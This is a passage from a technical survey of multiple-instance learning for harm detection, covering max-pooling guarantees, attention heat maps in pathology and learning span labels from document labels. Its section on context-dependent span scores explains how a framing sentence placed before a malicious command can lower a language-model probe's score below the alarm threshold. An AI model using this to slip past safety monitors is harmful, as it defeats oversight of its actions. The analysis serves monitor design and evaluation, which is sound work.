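The main argument for a one-way detector is that attackers can easily add harmless text. Anyone who discovers that a licence notice lowers the score can paste it into every session. Spammers similarly used to pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and Raff and Holt point out that one-way models prevent this whole class of attack. They also argue that a model that ignores the standard assumption where it is known to be true may do better in the laboratory but worse in use. This is persuasive in pathology, because a malignant tumour remains malignant however much healthy tissue surrounds it.

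In language, the surrounding text can make a harmful span harmless. A security lesson may print a working attack command to explain how to recognise it, and a news report may quote a threat in full. A one-way detector that scores spans separately can't flag the threat when one user sends it to another and also leave the news report unflagged. The report contains the threat, so it scores at least as high, and any threshold that catches the threat also catches the report. The people wrongly flagged are often teachers, journalists and victims who quote what somebody sent them. Dhrubo and colleagues accept that models without the one-way constraint may be better in some circumstances.

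Whether harmless text can cancel a harmful span depends largely on whether it changes the harm or only describes it differently. Working malware does the same damage even if it is labeled "for teaching purposes", so a ban on supplying malware suits a one-way rule, under which surrounding text can't cancel a harmful span. A threat quoted in a newspaper doesn't threaten the reader, so the detector has to consider the context. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as an explanation of how an attack works, which may be as useful to a criminal who claims to be teaching a security class as it is to real students.

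An excuse is also weaker evidence if it is easy to fake. Any user can type "I'm a journalist", but faking an account that the platform has verified as a newspaper's is much harder. An operator could therefore keep a one-way rule for the text and make exceptions based only on facts from outside the transcript. This would help a newsroom with a verified account, but not a bullied teenager who quotes an insult in a complaint.

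The guarantee stops harmless text from cancelling a harmful span, but it doesn't stop a detector from treating harmless text as a sign of harm. Liu and colleagues prove that a max-pooling model that fits its training data perfectly will ignore the background, but only if every kind of background found in positive bags also occurs in some negative bag. A jailbreak template that occurs only in harmful conversations breaks this condition.

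The one-way property does not make a detector accurate either. In one run on Camelyon16, mi-Net fitted the training slides almost perfectly but performed close to chance on the validation slides. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had memorised individual patches.

### Span scores that depend on context

The one-way guarantee of max pooling assumes that adding A leaves the scores of the spans in B unchanged. This holds for tissue patches that a network encodes one at a time, but not for tokens in a language model, whose activations depend on the text before them.

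Max pooling prevents the low scores of added text from offsetting a harmful span's high score, but added text can still lower the span's own score. Suppose a probe gives a malicious command a score of 5 and everything else −2, with an alarm threshold of 0. A user then inserts the sentence "The next example is from our course on spotting attacks" before the command. The new sentence's own score of −2 doesn't affect the maximum. But if the sentence changes the command's activations enough to lower the command's score to −1, the maximum falls from 5 to −1 and the alarm doesn't sound.

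In a model that processes text from left to right, as most current language models do, text added after a harmful span doesn't change the span's score, so the guarantee holds. Text added before the span can change its score, so an attacker has good reason to put the excuse first. In a model that processes text in both directions, such as BERT, text added on either side can change the score.

Scoring each chunk of a document separately means that harmless text directly affects only the score of its own chunk. If the chunks have a fixed length, though, inserted text also moves the boundaries and may split a harmful passage in two. Filler inserted between the words of a harmful passage can also lower a smoothed maximum.

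Neutral padding seems to have little effect on the score of a harmful span. In Kramár and colleagues' Gemini experiments, the default MultiMax probe missed hardly any long attacks, although some came after large amounts of harmless code. But nobody had written that code to make the requests look innocent. A preface that presents an attack as a lesson is a harder test, because training on real lessons may have taught the probe to lower its scores after such a preface.

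Training can further weaken the protection that max pooling offers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a network trained to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning using only labels for whole solutions. Its instances are prefixes, starting with the question and step one and adding one step at a time. With max pooling, the network soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix, which contains the whole solution and is therefore enough to predict the label. If a harm detector learned to do the same, its score would depend on activations that reflect the entire transcript, including any excuses in it. Taking the maximum would then offer little protection against harmless text placed before the end.

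The same work counts a prefix as wrong if it contains any mistake, so later steps can't make it right, and its main analysis excludes solutions that correct themselves. Under the equivalent rule for harm, a later explanation can't cancel an earlier harmful passage. A live monitor has little choice but to follow this rule, because it has to decide before the explanation arrives.

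## Whether highlighted parts explain the verdict: evidence from pathology

A reviewer who gets an alarm about a 500-turn conversation wants to know which turns caused it. Attention pooling gives every turn a weight, and these weights seem to identify the turns responsible. Pathology researchers have tested far more thoroughly than text researchers whether such weights explain a verdict.

Whole-slide images suit this kind of test. One slide yields between a few hundred and tens of thousands of patches and usually has a single diagnosis. *ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that malignant tissue may occupy as little as 5% of a slide, or 500 patches out of 10,000.

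In some slide collections, experts have also outlined the tumours. One of these, Camelyon16, has 270 training slides and 129 test slides of lymph nodes from two medical centres. Researchers can train a model on the slide labels alone and compare its heat map with the outlines. The outlines are incomplete on some slides, so a heat map can score lower for highlighting real cancer.

Tissue also has a technical advantage over text. The image encoder usually processes each patch separately, so removing a patch removes everything the model could learn from it. Removing a token's representation from a language model doesn't do this, because the representations of other tokens can contain information about it.

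### From max pooling to pretrained encoders

In 2019, Campanella and colleagues presented a cancer detector based on max pooling, which learns from only the highest-scoring part of each slide. Unsurprisingly, it needed many thousands of slides for training. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020; journal version 2021) introduced CLAM to reduce the number of slides needed. CLAM computes separate attention weights for each diagnosis and adds a training task that sorts patches into clusters.

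Attention then became the usual choice. In *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) found many studies that applied the 2018 attention method directly to particular cancers, partly because it appeared to show which patches mattered.

Since then, the largest improvements have come from better image encoders. Older systems used networks trained on everyday photographs, while newer ones use *foundation models* such as UNI, which are trained on large collections of tissue images. Ye and colleagues tested three encoders on Camelyon16, pairing each with the original attention pooling and with their own method, ASMIL.

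| Encoder | Attention pooling (2018) | ASMIL (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on everyday photographs | 0.790 | 0.870 |
| Small vision transformer, trained on tissue | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| UNI | 0.996 | 0.998 |

*All figures are AUCs.*

With UNI, the choice of pooling method hardly affects the verdict on this collection. It can still affect the heat map, because two models that agree on nearly every slide can highlight different patches.

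### Attention on too few patches

Several groups have found that attention pooling gives most of the weight to a handful of patches. Ye and colleagues blame the softmax function, which turns differences between attention scores into ratios between weights. Suppose the tumour patches on a slide have attention scores between 3 and 6. The highest-scoring patch then gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of the lowest-scoring one, although both show cancer.

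Training does little to correct this. Once a few tumour patches produce the right diagnosis, the loss is close to zero, and giving weight to the rest would barely reduce it.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, called the *temperature*, evens out the weights but also raises those of healthy patches. To bring the ratio between the two tumour patches down to 1.05, the temperature would have to be about 61. A healthy patch would then have 91% of the weight of the lowest tumour patch, and the result would be close to a plain average. Ye and colleagues propose a *normalised sigmoid* instead:

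a_k = sigm(e_k) / [sigm(e₁) + … + sigm(e_K)]

Because the sigmoid levels off near 1, the two tumour patches get almost equal weights, again with a ratio of about 1.05. A healthy patch gets 5% of the weight of the lower-weighted tumour patch.

Spreading weight more evenly can bring back dilution, though. If 50 of 10,000 patches show a tumour and score 3, and the rest score −3, softmax gives the tumour patches 67% of the total weight and the normalised sigmoid gives them 9%. ASMIL therefore uses the sigmoid only in a helper network during training. When Ye and colleagues also used it in the main network, the F1 score on Camelyon16 fell from 0.965 to 0.920. They attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, but dilution may have contributed.

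They also counted the cancer slides on which a heat map covered every outlined region. They rescaled each slide's weights from 0 to 1 and treated any region below 0.5 as missed. ASMIL covered every region on 54.6% of the slides, CLAM on 46.9% and TransMIL on 3.2%. This test penalises concentrated attention harshly, because one dominant patch can push every other tumour patch below 0.5 even if they all rank above the healthy tissue. But a pathologist who looks only at the bright areas would miss those patches too.

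### Weights that change during training

Ye and colleagues also report that attention weights keep moving from one *epoch*, or pass through the training data, to the next. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a and b are a slide's weights in two successive epochs and m is their average,

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ a_k log(a_k/m_k) + ½ Σ b_k log(b_k/m_k)

The result is 0 if the weights stay the same and log 2, or about 0.69, if they move to entirely different patches. On a slide with two patches, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.37.

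For several attention methods on Camelyon16 and BRACS, a collection of 547 slides of breast tissue, this measure kept fluctuating instead of settling near zero. A heat map can therefore depend on the epoch at which the developer stopped training. The evidence is a set of curves for individual slides, so it doesn't establish how common large swings are.

An algebraic result in the same work suggests why the slide's label can't settle the weights. Suppose some numbers ψ₁ to ψ_K, not all zero, satisfy

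Σ ψ_k = 0 and Σ ψ_k h_k = 0

where h_k is the representation of patch k. Adding a small multiple of ψ_k to each weight a_k then leaves the pooled vector, and so the verdict, exactly the same. Such numbers always exist when a slide has at least two more patches than there are entries in each representation, and Ye and colleagues found them for 99.2% of the slides in Camelyon16. They use the result to explain why matching a network's pooled output doesn't stabilise its attention. It also means that many heat maps are compatible with one verdict, although a real attention network can't produce all of them, since it computes every weight with the same formula.

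ASMIL's remedy is an *anchor*, a slowly changing copy of the attention network. After each training step, the anchor's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the main network's parameters θ:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

A penalty then pulls the main network's weights towards the anchor's. Adding the anchor to ordinary attention pooling raised its F1 score on BRACS from 0.680 to 0.751, and using the normalised sigmoid in the anchor raised it to 0.753. On Camelyon16, the two changes together raised it from 0.914 to 0.953. The gains were usually smaller for other methods, and one of the twelve F1 scores fell by 0.001.

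Training the same model again can also produce a different explanation. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) compared the patches with the highest attention across runs with different random seeds. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of patches shared by two sets divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was 0.329. For sets of equal size, that means about half the patches in one also appear in the other. The verdict was much more stable, changing in only 12.8% of cases.

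*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) tested the reliability of attention on artificial sets in which the importance of every instance was known. It recommends combining several trained models instead of trusting the explanation from one. When a detector is already in use, reviewers can also treat disagreement between the models as a sign that an explanation may be unreliable.

### Overfitting

A collection may have only a few hundred slides, each with thousands of similar patches. A large network can memorise accidental details of the patches, and attention can then highlight those details because they helped on the training slides. On Camelyon16, the validation scores of ordinary attention pooling rose and then declined as training continued.

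ASMIL compresses each slide into 8 or 16 learned summary vectors and randomly discards about half of them at each training step, so the classifier can't depend on any single vector. With random discarding, the scores stayed high in later epochs. F1 on BRACS improved modestly in the end, from 0.765 to 0.781, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.042.

Overfitting also occurs without attention, as when the max-pooling network mi-Net memorised patches in one run on Camelyon16. The harm to a heat map is hard to notice, because a memorised patch can look as convincing as a tumour to anyone who isn't a pathologist.

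### Keeping and removing patches

A direct way to test an explanation is to change the slide. Let f(X) be the model's output for all the patches X, let S be the highlighted patches, and let X_S be the slide with only those patches. Li and Su call S *sufficient* if

|f(X_S) − f(X)| ≤ δ_s

and *necessary* if

|f(X without S) − f(X)| ≥ δ_n

where δ_s and δ_n are thresholds that the researcher chooses. A sufficient set produces nearly the same output by itself, and the output changes a lot when a necessary set is missing. The whole slide is always sufficient, so an explanation also has to be small. DeYoung and colleagues had popularised similar tests for text in 2020, with a benchmark called ERASER.

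Li and Su ran both tests with nine pooling methods on nine collections. They scored the four diagnosis collections by *Macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class. They scored the five survival collections by the *C-index*, the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. The table gives the average change in score.

| Patches | Keep only these | Remove these |
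|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient (the output is most sensitive to them) | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Chosen by GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Attention chooses patches far better than chance, but it partly fails both tests. The patches it highlights don't fully support the model's predictions by themselves, and the model does almost as well without them.

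The exact figures may be unreliable because Li and Su report them inconsistently. They describe the loss of 0.078 as a fall in Macro-F1, although more than half of the collections use the C-index. Their table gives an average loss of 0.033, but they also report 0.107 for what is, by their definitions, the same quantity. On BRACS alone, removing the 5% of patches with the most attention lowered the score by 0.151. The models may therefore depend on the highlighted patches more than the 0.033 suggests.

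### Redundant evidence

A small effect from removal is also ambiguous. Suppose a slide has two tumours, A and B, and a max-pooling model scores each tumour 0.9 and healthy tissue 0.1.

| Patches | Score with only these | Score without these |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tumours A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A healthy area | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Removing tumour A doesn't change the verdict because its patches are redundant, and removing healthy tissue doesn't change it because those patches are irrelevant. Keeping only one set of patches at a time distinguishes the two cases, since tumour A is sufficient for the verdict and the healthy tissue isn't. Removing both tumours together also shows that the model depends on them.

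On real slides, separate sets of patches can often each support the same diagnosis. Li and Su searched the BRACS validation slides for separate sets that each kept the predicted diagnosis and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. With sets of eight patches, 72.67% of the slides had at least two such sets, and the average was 2.2. With sets of 32, the share was only 29.00%, at least partly because larger sets use up the evidence faster. Random sets of eight almost never met these criteria.

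In the same search, taking the patches with the most attention found at least two sufficient sets on 70.89% of the slides. This supports attention's defenders, since the highest-ranked patches often contain enough evidence, but the ranking doesn't show that a second group of patches would have done as well.

Conversely, a set can be necessary but not sufficient. For example, someone may ask another person to stop contacting them and then receive another invitation. Each message is necessary to show harassment, but neither is sufficient alone. A reviewer who sees only the highest-weighted turn would find nothing wrong with it.

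### Heat maps and expert outlines

Comparing a heat map with an outline of the tumour tests something different from removing parts of the image. A model might base its diagnosis on inflammation near the tumour. An accurate heat map would then highlight the inflammation and not match the outline, but a reviewer who uses the map to find cancer still needs the two to match.

The usual measure is the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the overlap between the highlighted area and the outlined area, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the two areas are equal in size, it equals the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline. Li and Su measured it on Camelyon16 before and after adding GCE-MIL to six methods.

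| Method | Dice | Dice with GCE-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.421 | 0.547 |
| CLAM | 0.459 | 0.572 |
| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.398 |
| DSMIL | 0.259 | 0.476 |
| CAMIL (attention that takes neighbouring patches into account) | 0.515 | 0.589 |
| DTFD-MIL (splits each slide into smaller bags) | 0.525 | 0.604 |

TransMIL has by far the lowest score, yet in tests by Ye and colleagues it classified Camelyon16 slides about as well as attention pooling (AUC 0.943 versus 0.945). Classifying slides well is therefore poor evidence that a model's heat maps are good.

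Ye and colleagues report the same Dice scores as Li and Su for the five older methods that both studies cover. The match is probably not independent confirmation, because the two papers describe different image encoders, which should have produced slightly different results. For TransMIL, the average share of tumours found at several fixed rates of false alarms is 0.087 in Ye and colleagues' paper but 0.487 in Li and Su's.

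Attention maps are particularly weak at highlighting small tumours. *Diagnose Like a Pathologist* (2023) found in a visual comparison on Camelyon16 that CLAM highlighted most of the large metastases but did badly on tiny ones and on isolated tumour cells. ASMIL can also give little attention to a small tumour, especially when a large one is on the same slide. Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so weight on the large tumour leaves less for the small one, and the diagnosis is correct without the small one.

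Expert approval of heat maps is weaker evidence than measuring the maps against outlined regions. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* includes heat maps that pathologists reviewed, but presents them only as qualitative evidence because the model learned from slide labels alone.

A heat map should also do better than a guess that ignores the image. Harvey and colleagues found that learned attention did worse on CT scans than favouring the middle slices, which works because disease appears more often there. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since their three collections held more than 33,000 scans and over four million slices.

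Their remedy, *Normal Guidance*, penalises attention weights that depart from a bell-shaped curve. The centre and width of the curve come from the weights themselves, so it can move to wherever the disease is. On two of the three collections, the penalty brought the AUC for finding diseased slices within 0.03 of a ceiling estimated by training with labels for individual slices.

### Staining and other shortcuts

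Laboratories dye tissue before scanning it, and the resulting colours vary between institutions. If most cancer slides in a training set come from one hospital, a model can learn that hospital's colours instead of the signs of cancer. Wang, Mao and colleagues describe one countermeasure, *domain-adversarial* training, which discourages the encoder from keeping information about where a slide came from.

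Attention maps may not reliably reveal such a shortcut. In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque and Yüce (2024) altered patches so that the alterations correlated with the slide labels, then checked whether the maps highlighted them. The maps generally highlighted the relevant patches, but their reliability depended on the type and number of alterations.

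That experiment is a favourable case for attention because it altered particular patches, which a heat map can highlight. A hospital's stain colours the whole slide, so the model could give its largest weights to tumour patches and still base the diagnosis on their colour. The heat map would look right anyway. *SCALE* (2026) argues more generally that attention maps show where the evidence is but not which features of the tissue drive the decision.

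Slides from unfamiliar hospitals are a better test. On Camelyon17, Ye and colleagues trained on 300 slides from three hospitals and tested on 200 from two others. With the small vision transformer, ASMIL had an F1 score of 0.689, compared with 0.647 for the best competing method. But with UNI, its AUC was 0.866, below the 0.885 for ordinary attention pooling. So more stable attention doesn't consistently help a model at a new hospital.

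### What the defenders say, and the repairs

The CLAM paper does not claim to give exact outlines, and it warns that attention scores are relative, showing only which regions of a slide the model treats as more important than others. This is a reasonable defense of a low Dice score, but not of poor results on the removal tests, which measure importance to the model. Redundancy among patches better explains those results, though it can't explain why the highlighted patches are often insufficient alone.

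Critics reply that a number designed for one job shouldn't do another. Liu and Ji (2024), in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that training chooses attention weights to build a good representation of the whole bag, which leaves them some distance from good labels for its instances. They suggest using the bag classifier itself. If f encodes an instance and g classifies the pooled result, the score of a single instance x is

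T(x) = g(f(x))

They justify this by imagining a bag containing only copies of x. Under the standard assumption, that bag has the same label as x, so a perfect bag classifier must also classify x correctly.

Real classifiers aren't perfect, and g has learned from pooled vectors, which may differ considerably from the vector of a single instance. Liu and Ji therefore train an additional network to correct T. Their argument also fails if the detector treats the absence of something, such as a licence notice, as a sign of harm. The detector will then flag a single harmless span because the span doesn't contain the notice.

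GCE-MIL instead trains the model to base its verdict on a small set of patches. It gives each patch a gate between 0 and 1 and penalises the model if the average gate exceeds 0.05. The gates also have to match eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "mitotic activity", that Li and Su chose before training. The method combines the matches with a noisy-or, so a patch adds little if others already show the same feature. After training, it keeps patches with gates above 0.5 and adds more until they cover all eight descriptions.

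The descriptions seem to matter. Removing the chosen patches lowered the score by 0.412 with the full method, but by 0.115 when Li and Su replaced the descriptions with random ones, about the same as with no descriptions. GCE-MIL also raised Macro-F1 by an average of 0.024 and the C-index by 0.014, and the overlap between the patches chosen in different runs rose from 0.329 to 0.606.

However, GCE-MIL trains a new model to rely on the patches it selects, so part of its success in the removal test comes from that training. A hospital can't use the method to explain a detector it already has and would need to replace that detector with one trained this way. Even with this training, Li and Su found that on most collections the selected patches failed the necessity test more often than the sufficiency test, because other areas of the slide contained similar evidence.

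An experimenter can test an existing model by removing patches and measuring the change in output, a method called *occlusion*. With equally small sets of patches, occlusion did slightly better than attention but took 8.7 times as long. The score with only the chosen patches was 0.668 for occlusion and 0.640 for attention, and removing those patches lowered the score by 0.052 and 0.033, respectively.

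Other repairs have less published detail. *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging* (2020) used gradients to find the features the model relied on and built heat maps from those alone, which improved the classification of patches. *CAR-MIL* (2026) trains a second, counterfactual attention branch, and its attention weights matched the important digits in artificial bags better than ordinary attention did. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) rejects attention maps as unfaithful to how a model makes predictions, and explains the predictions through named concepts instead.

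### What should carry over to text

These experiments used tissue or other images, so applying their findings to documents is an inference, and that inference is safer for some failures than for others.

The algebra that makes different sets of weights interchangeable applies to any averaged vectors. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 8,192 numbers per token as input, so in any document of at least 8,194 tokens, many different sets of weights produce the same pooled vector. Long transcripts far exceed that length. It is unclear whether a text probe's weights fluctuate during training, because a simple probe has much less freedom than the networks Ye and colleagues studied.

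The concentration of attention should also carry over to attention probes, since they use the same softmax. A conversation with a long series of insults and one brief threat resembles a slide with a large tumour and a tiny one. If the insults are enough for the verdict, the highlights could leave out the threat, which a moderator would most want to see.

The amount of redundant evidence will depend on the kind of harm. If a harasser sends thirty abusive messages, plenty of evidence remains after a reviewer removes the highlighted one, so reviewers could infer little about that message from a small effect on the verdict. If a coding session contains only one malicious command, no other evidence can replace it, and a small effect should count against the explanation.

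The closest counterpart to a hospital's stain is a feature present throughout a document, such as its language, its formatting or the style of the model that generated it. Highlighted spans cannot show that a detector relies on such a feature.

Removal is harder to interpret in text than in pathology images. A language model's activations for later tokens contain information about earlier ones, so a probe may still detect a malicious command after the experimenter drops the command's tokens from the average. The experimenter can instead delete the words and run the language model again, but this can change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, without the user's request to delete a folder, an agent that deletes it appears to have acted without permission.

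## What labels on whole documents can teach about spans

Platforms rarely have text with the harmful passages marked, the way pathologists outline tumours on slides. A detector trained on bans and user reports could classify new accounts accurately and still misidentify which messages were abusive.

### How many documents a detector needs

In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of documents a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of their length. Learning from whole-document labels is therefore not hopeless for long documents, even though a single label for 10,000 spans gives very little information about each one.

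Their proof uses the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any labels, so it takes more examples to find out which of its rules is right. Suppose a family of span rules has VC dimension d, and there are m documents of r spans each. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, the rules can label these r·m spans in at most (e·r·m/d)^d ways. The span labels determine the document labels, so the rules can't label the documents in more ways than that. There are 2^m possible ways to label m documents, so the rules can produce all of them only if

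2^m ≤ (e·r·m/d)^d

As m increases, the left side eventually outgrows the right, which limits m. Sabato and Tishby work out that the VC dimension for documents is at most

2d · log₂(2e·r)

or 16, if that is larger. Going from 10 spans per document to 10,000 raises this limit by a factor of only 2.7. They also prove that some growth is unavoidable when the span rules are linear and the standard assumption holds.

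The result holds for any fixed way of turning span labels into a document label, as long as the learner knows it beforehand, even if the spans in a document depend on one another. But the guarantee covers only judgments about documents, and it doesn't mean that a computer can find the right rule quickly. For boxes like those in the musk experiment, an algorithm that ran efficiently on both large bags and many features would also efficiently solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

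### The greeting in banned accounts

Sabato and Tishby use a small example to explain why a learner can't always infer instance labels from bag labels. If every bag holds a positive instance and a negative one, every bag is positive, and the labels don't show which instance is which. A rule that labels every instance positive classifies every bag correctly, even though it mislabels the negative instances.

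The problem would be much easier if spans were independent. In 1998, Blum and Kalai proved that with independent instances, learning from bags is about as easy as learning from single instances with random labelling errors in one class. Every kind of harmless span would then be equally likely to appear in a harmful document, while harmful spans would never appear in a harmless one. Spans in real messages aren't independent, because scammers share scripts, so some innocent phrases occur mainly in accounts that also contain a scam.

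Suppose a platform trains a max-pooling detector on 1,000 banned accounts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The greeting "Good day, dear friend" appears in 600 of the banned accounts and 30 of the ordinary ones. The platform banned the 600 accounts for fraudulent requests for money, which the greeting merely preceded. If the greeting is the highest-scoring message in b banned accounts and g ordinary ones, the score that minimises the training loss is

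b / (b + g)

At first the detector doesn't recognise any of the fraudulent requests, so it attributes all 600 bans to the greeting. As it learns to recognise the requests, it attributes more and more of the bans to them instead.

| Situation | Banned accounts where the greeting scores highest | Ordinary accounts where it does | Best score for the greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises no fraudulent requests | 600 | 30 | 0.95 |
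| It recognises them in 420 of the 600 accounts | 180 | 30 | 0.86 |
| The same, with ten times as much data of the same kind | 1,800 | 300 | 0.86 |
| It recognises them in 580 of the 600 accounts | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| It recognises them in 420, and the platform adds 570 ordinary accounts with the greeting | 180 | 600 | 0.23 |

Collecting ten times as much data would leave the score at 0.86, because the proportions would stay the same. The score would fall if the detector got better at recognising the requests, or if the platform added ordinary accounts that use the greeting. If the platform labelled each message separately, the greeting would be labelled harmless in all 630 accounts, and its best score would be 0.

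Measuring accuracy on whole accounts does not reveal this problem. The greeting's score of 0.86 is above the alarm threshold of 0.5, so the detector catches 180 more banned accounts and wrongly flags 30 ordinary ones, which raises accuracy in a test on similar accounts. But the 30 ordinary users may come from a region where the greeting is common, and the platform may have thousands more users there. A moderator who opens the highlighted message in one of the 180 banned accounts will find only a polite greeting.

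Bans also reflect the habits of past moderators. If moderators were too quick to ban speakers of one dialect, a detector trained on their decisions can learn to flag that dialect.

### Which pooling rules can learn spans

In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), Jang and Kwon examined whether the choice of pooling rule affects a method's ability to learn instances. They count a method as able to learn instances if, given enough training bags, its error on instances gets close to the lowest possible for that kind of method. They assume the method can already learn to classify bags.

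Three of the designs they compare use attention. If h_k is the representation of instance k, a_k its attention weight and g a classifier, the bag's score is

g(a₁h₁ + … + a_K h_K) for attention pooling

g(a₁h₁) + … + g(a_K h_K) for *additive pooling*

a₁·g(h₁) + … + a_K·g(h_K) for *conjunctive pooling*

Jang and Kwon conclude that a model can't learn to classify instances if it merges their representations before classifying them, with or without attention. Additive pooling also fails, because each instance's weight depends on the whole bag and changes the vector that the classifier receives. Pooling separate instance scores without attention works if the instances are independent. Only conjunctive pooling works in general, because the classifier scores each instance from its own features alone.

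Their experiment on bags of handwritten digits fits these conclusions.

| Method | AUC on bags | AUC on instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best of the six methods in this experiment at classifying bags and the worst at classifying instances. Similarly, it had classified tissue slides well but highlighted tumours badly.

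However, the theorems guarantee less than they seem to. In Sabato and Tishby's example, every bag has the same label, so no pooling rule can tell the two kinds of instance apart. In Jang and Kwon's formal set-up, the training data pair each instance with the label of its bag. By that standard, a high score for the greeting is correct in 95% of the accounts that contain it.

The theorems are also hard to apply to probes. For a linear attention probe, attention pooling and conjunctive pooling are the same, because the order of weighting and scoring makes no difference. Jang and Kwon also find that instance scores shouldn't depend on position or on neighbouring instances, though attention weights may. On synthetic time series, adding positions to the weights improved the ranking of important moments from 0.676 to 0.727, where 1 is perfect, while adding them to the scores lowered it to 0.642.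 A language model's activations always contain information about position and neighbouring text. Removing it would make sense only if spans could be judged out of context, and in conversations they often can't be.

### Offensive tweets, live streams and stories

Training on document labels has come closest to matching training on span labels when bags were short and contained many offensive instances. Liu and colleagues, who proposed learning from reports and bans, grouped similar, individually labelled tweets into bags of two to eight. They trained the language model BERT either on labels for 4,152 bags or on labels for the 20,496 tweets inside them. Their pooling method gives more weight to tweets with higher offensiveness scores, then moves each tweet's score towards the score of its bag.

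This method used a fifth as many labels as training on tweet labels, and its F1 score for classifying single tweets was about one point lower (0.792 against 0.801). Taking the maximum of the tweet scores gave 0.775, and taking the mean gave 0.643. The method did slightly better than training on tweet labels at classifying bags (0.779 against 0.770).

The saving is hypothetical, because Liu and colleagues computed the bag labels from the tweet labels instead of collecting real reports or bans. The task was also favourable, since about 40% of the tweets in offensive bags were offensive. A ban for one abusive message among 500 gives much less information about each message.

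They built a second data set from real tweets and their replies, and used a model to label the training tweets. On a hand-labelled test set, that model mislabelled 19.2% of tweets but only 12.1% of bags, because a mistake about one tweet doesn't change the bag's label if another tweet in the bag is offensive. This doesn't help with long harmless documents, where a single false alarm among hundreds of spans makes the document's label wrong.

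In *Live or Lie*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had labels only for whole live-streaming rooms on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. In a typical scam, the streamer promotes a fake job, planted viewers praise it, and victims then lose their money elsewhere. An instance is everything one user does within 100 seconds. The larger of the two data sets had 176,347 training rooms, each with about 700 actions by 35 users in the first half hour. The researchers' method, AC-MIL, passes information between instances and summarises the room by user and by time slot.

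The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged rooms that are risky, averaged over all detection rates. Random guessing would score about 0.09 on this data. AC-MIL scored 0.768, compared with 0.735 for the best earlier multiple-instance method, 0.728 for the max-pooling network mi-Net, and 0.719 for a transformer that read the actions as one sequence. In a later test on two days of data from the platform, AC-MIL scored 0.736 and the better of two models already in use scored 0.638.

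Room labels were therefore enough to train a better detector of risky rooms. But the researchers kept only ten harmless rooms for every risky one. At a false positive rate of 10%, AC-MIL caught 87% of risky rooms in the larger data set. If one room in 1,000 were risky, these rates would produce about 115 false alarms for each risky room caught.

The evidence about spans is much weaker. AC-MIL highlights instances by their attention weights, and the researchers support the highlights with case studies. In one, planted viewers stand out soon after the streamer's sales pitch. Measuring how often the highlights are right would require instance labels, which may not exist, since a viewer's claim to have earned money from a job is suspicious mainly because of what the streamer and the other viewers are doing.

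In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh tested document labels on longer texts, including stories with trigger warnings, which alert readers to distressing content. There are 32 possible warnings, and a story can have several. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the story into windows of 256 tokens, with a new window starting every 64 tokens, so that most tokens fall into four windows.
2. Use the language model RoBERTa to turn each window into a vector.
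3. Give each window 32 scores, one per warning, with a single linear layer.
4. For each warning, take the highest score of any window as the score of the story.

This is max pooling applied 32 times, so different passages can support different warnings. The method had a macro-F1 of 0.37 and a micro-F1 of 0.75, slightly above the best earlier system's 0.352 and 0.74. Macro-F1 counts every warning equally, while common warnings dominate micro-F1, so the gap means the method does much worse on rare warnings.

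The researchers then used the same model to classify single passages for seven of the warnings, such as violence and racism. It was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, a general-purpose language model. The passages came from a search for text likely to contain trigger words, which makes them harder to classify than random ones. But some may come from stories in the training set, which could make them easier.

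A model trained on labels for 817 news outlets was much less accurate on single articles than on whole outlets. It placed new outlets on a scale of left, centre and right with an average error of 0.22 steps, better than the previous best of 0.32. On individual articles its error was 0.69, compared with 0.27 for a system trained on article labels. Answering "centre" every time would give an error of 0.67 if the three classes were equally common.

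One likely reason is that biased outlets also publish neutral articles. Another is that a phrase can identify an outlet's politics without being biased itself. In one excerpt from a left-leaning outlet, the words "fossil fuel industry" strongly influenced the score. A neutral article could use the same words, just as an ordinary user could use the scammers' greeting.

SRI International, where the researchers work, advertises *MIL-BERT* as having "performance and explainability guarantees". The performance guarantee refers to the memory saved by the double-pass trick. It doesn't limit the error rate. Even with this trick, one training step on a million-token text can take nearly 100 seconds.

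As usual with max pooling, the explainability guarantee is that the highlighted window determined the verdict. That window may still contain nothing harmful. For example, a detector that flags accounts because of their greeting would satisfy both guarantees.

### Paying for finer labels

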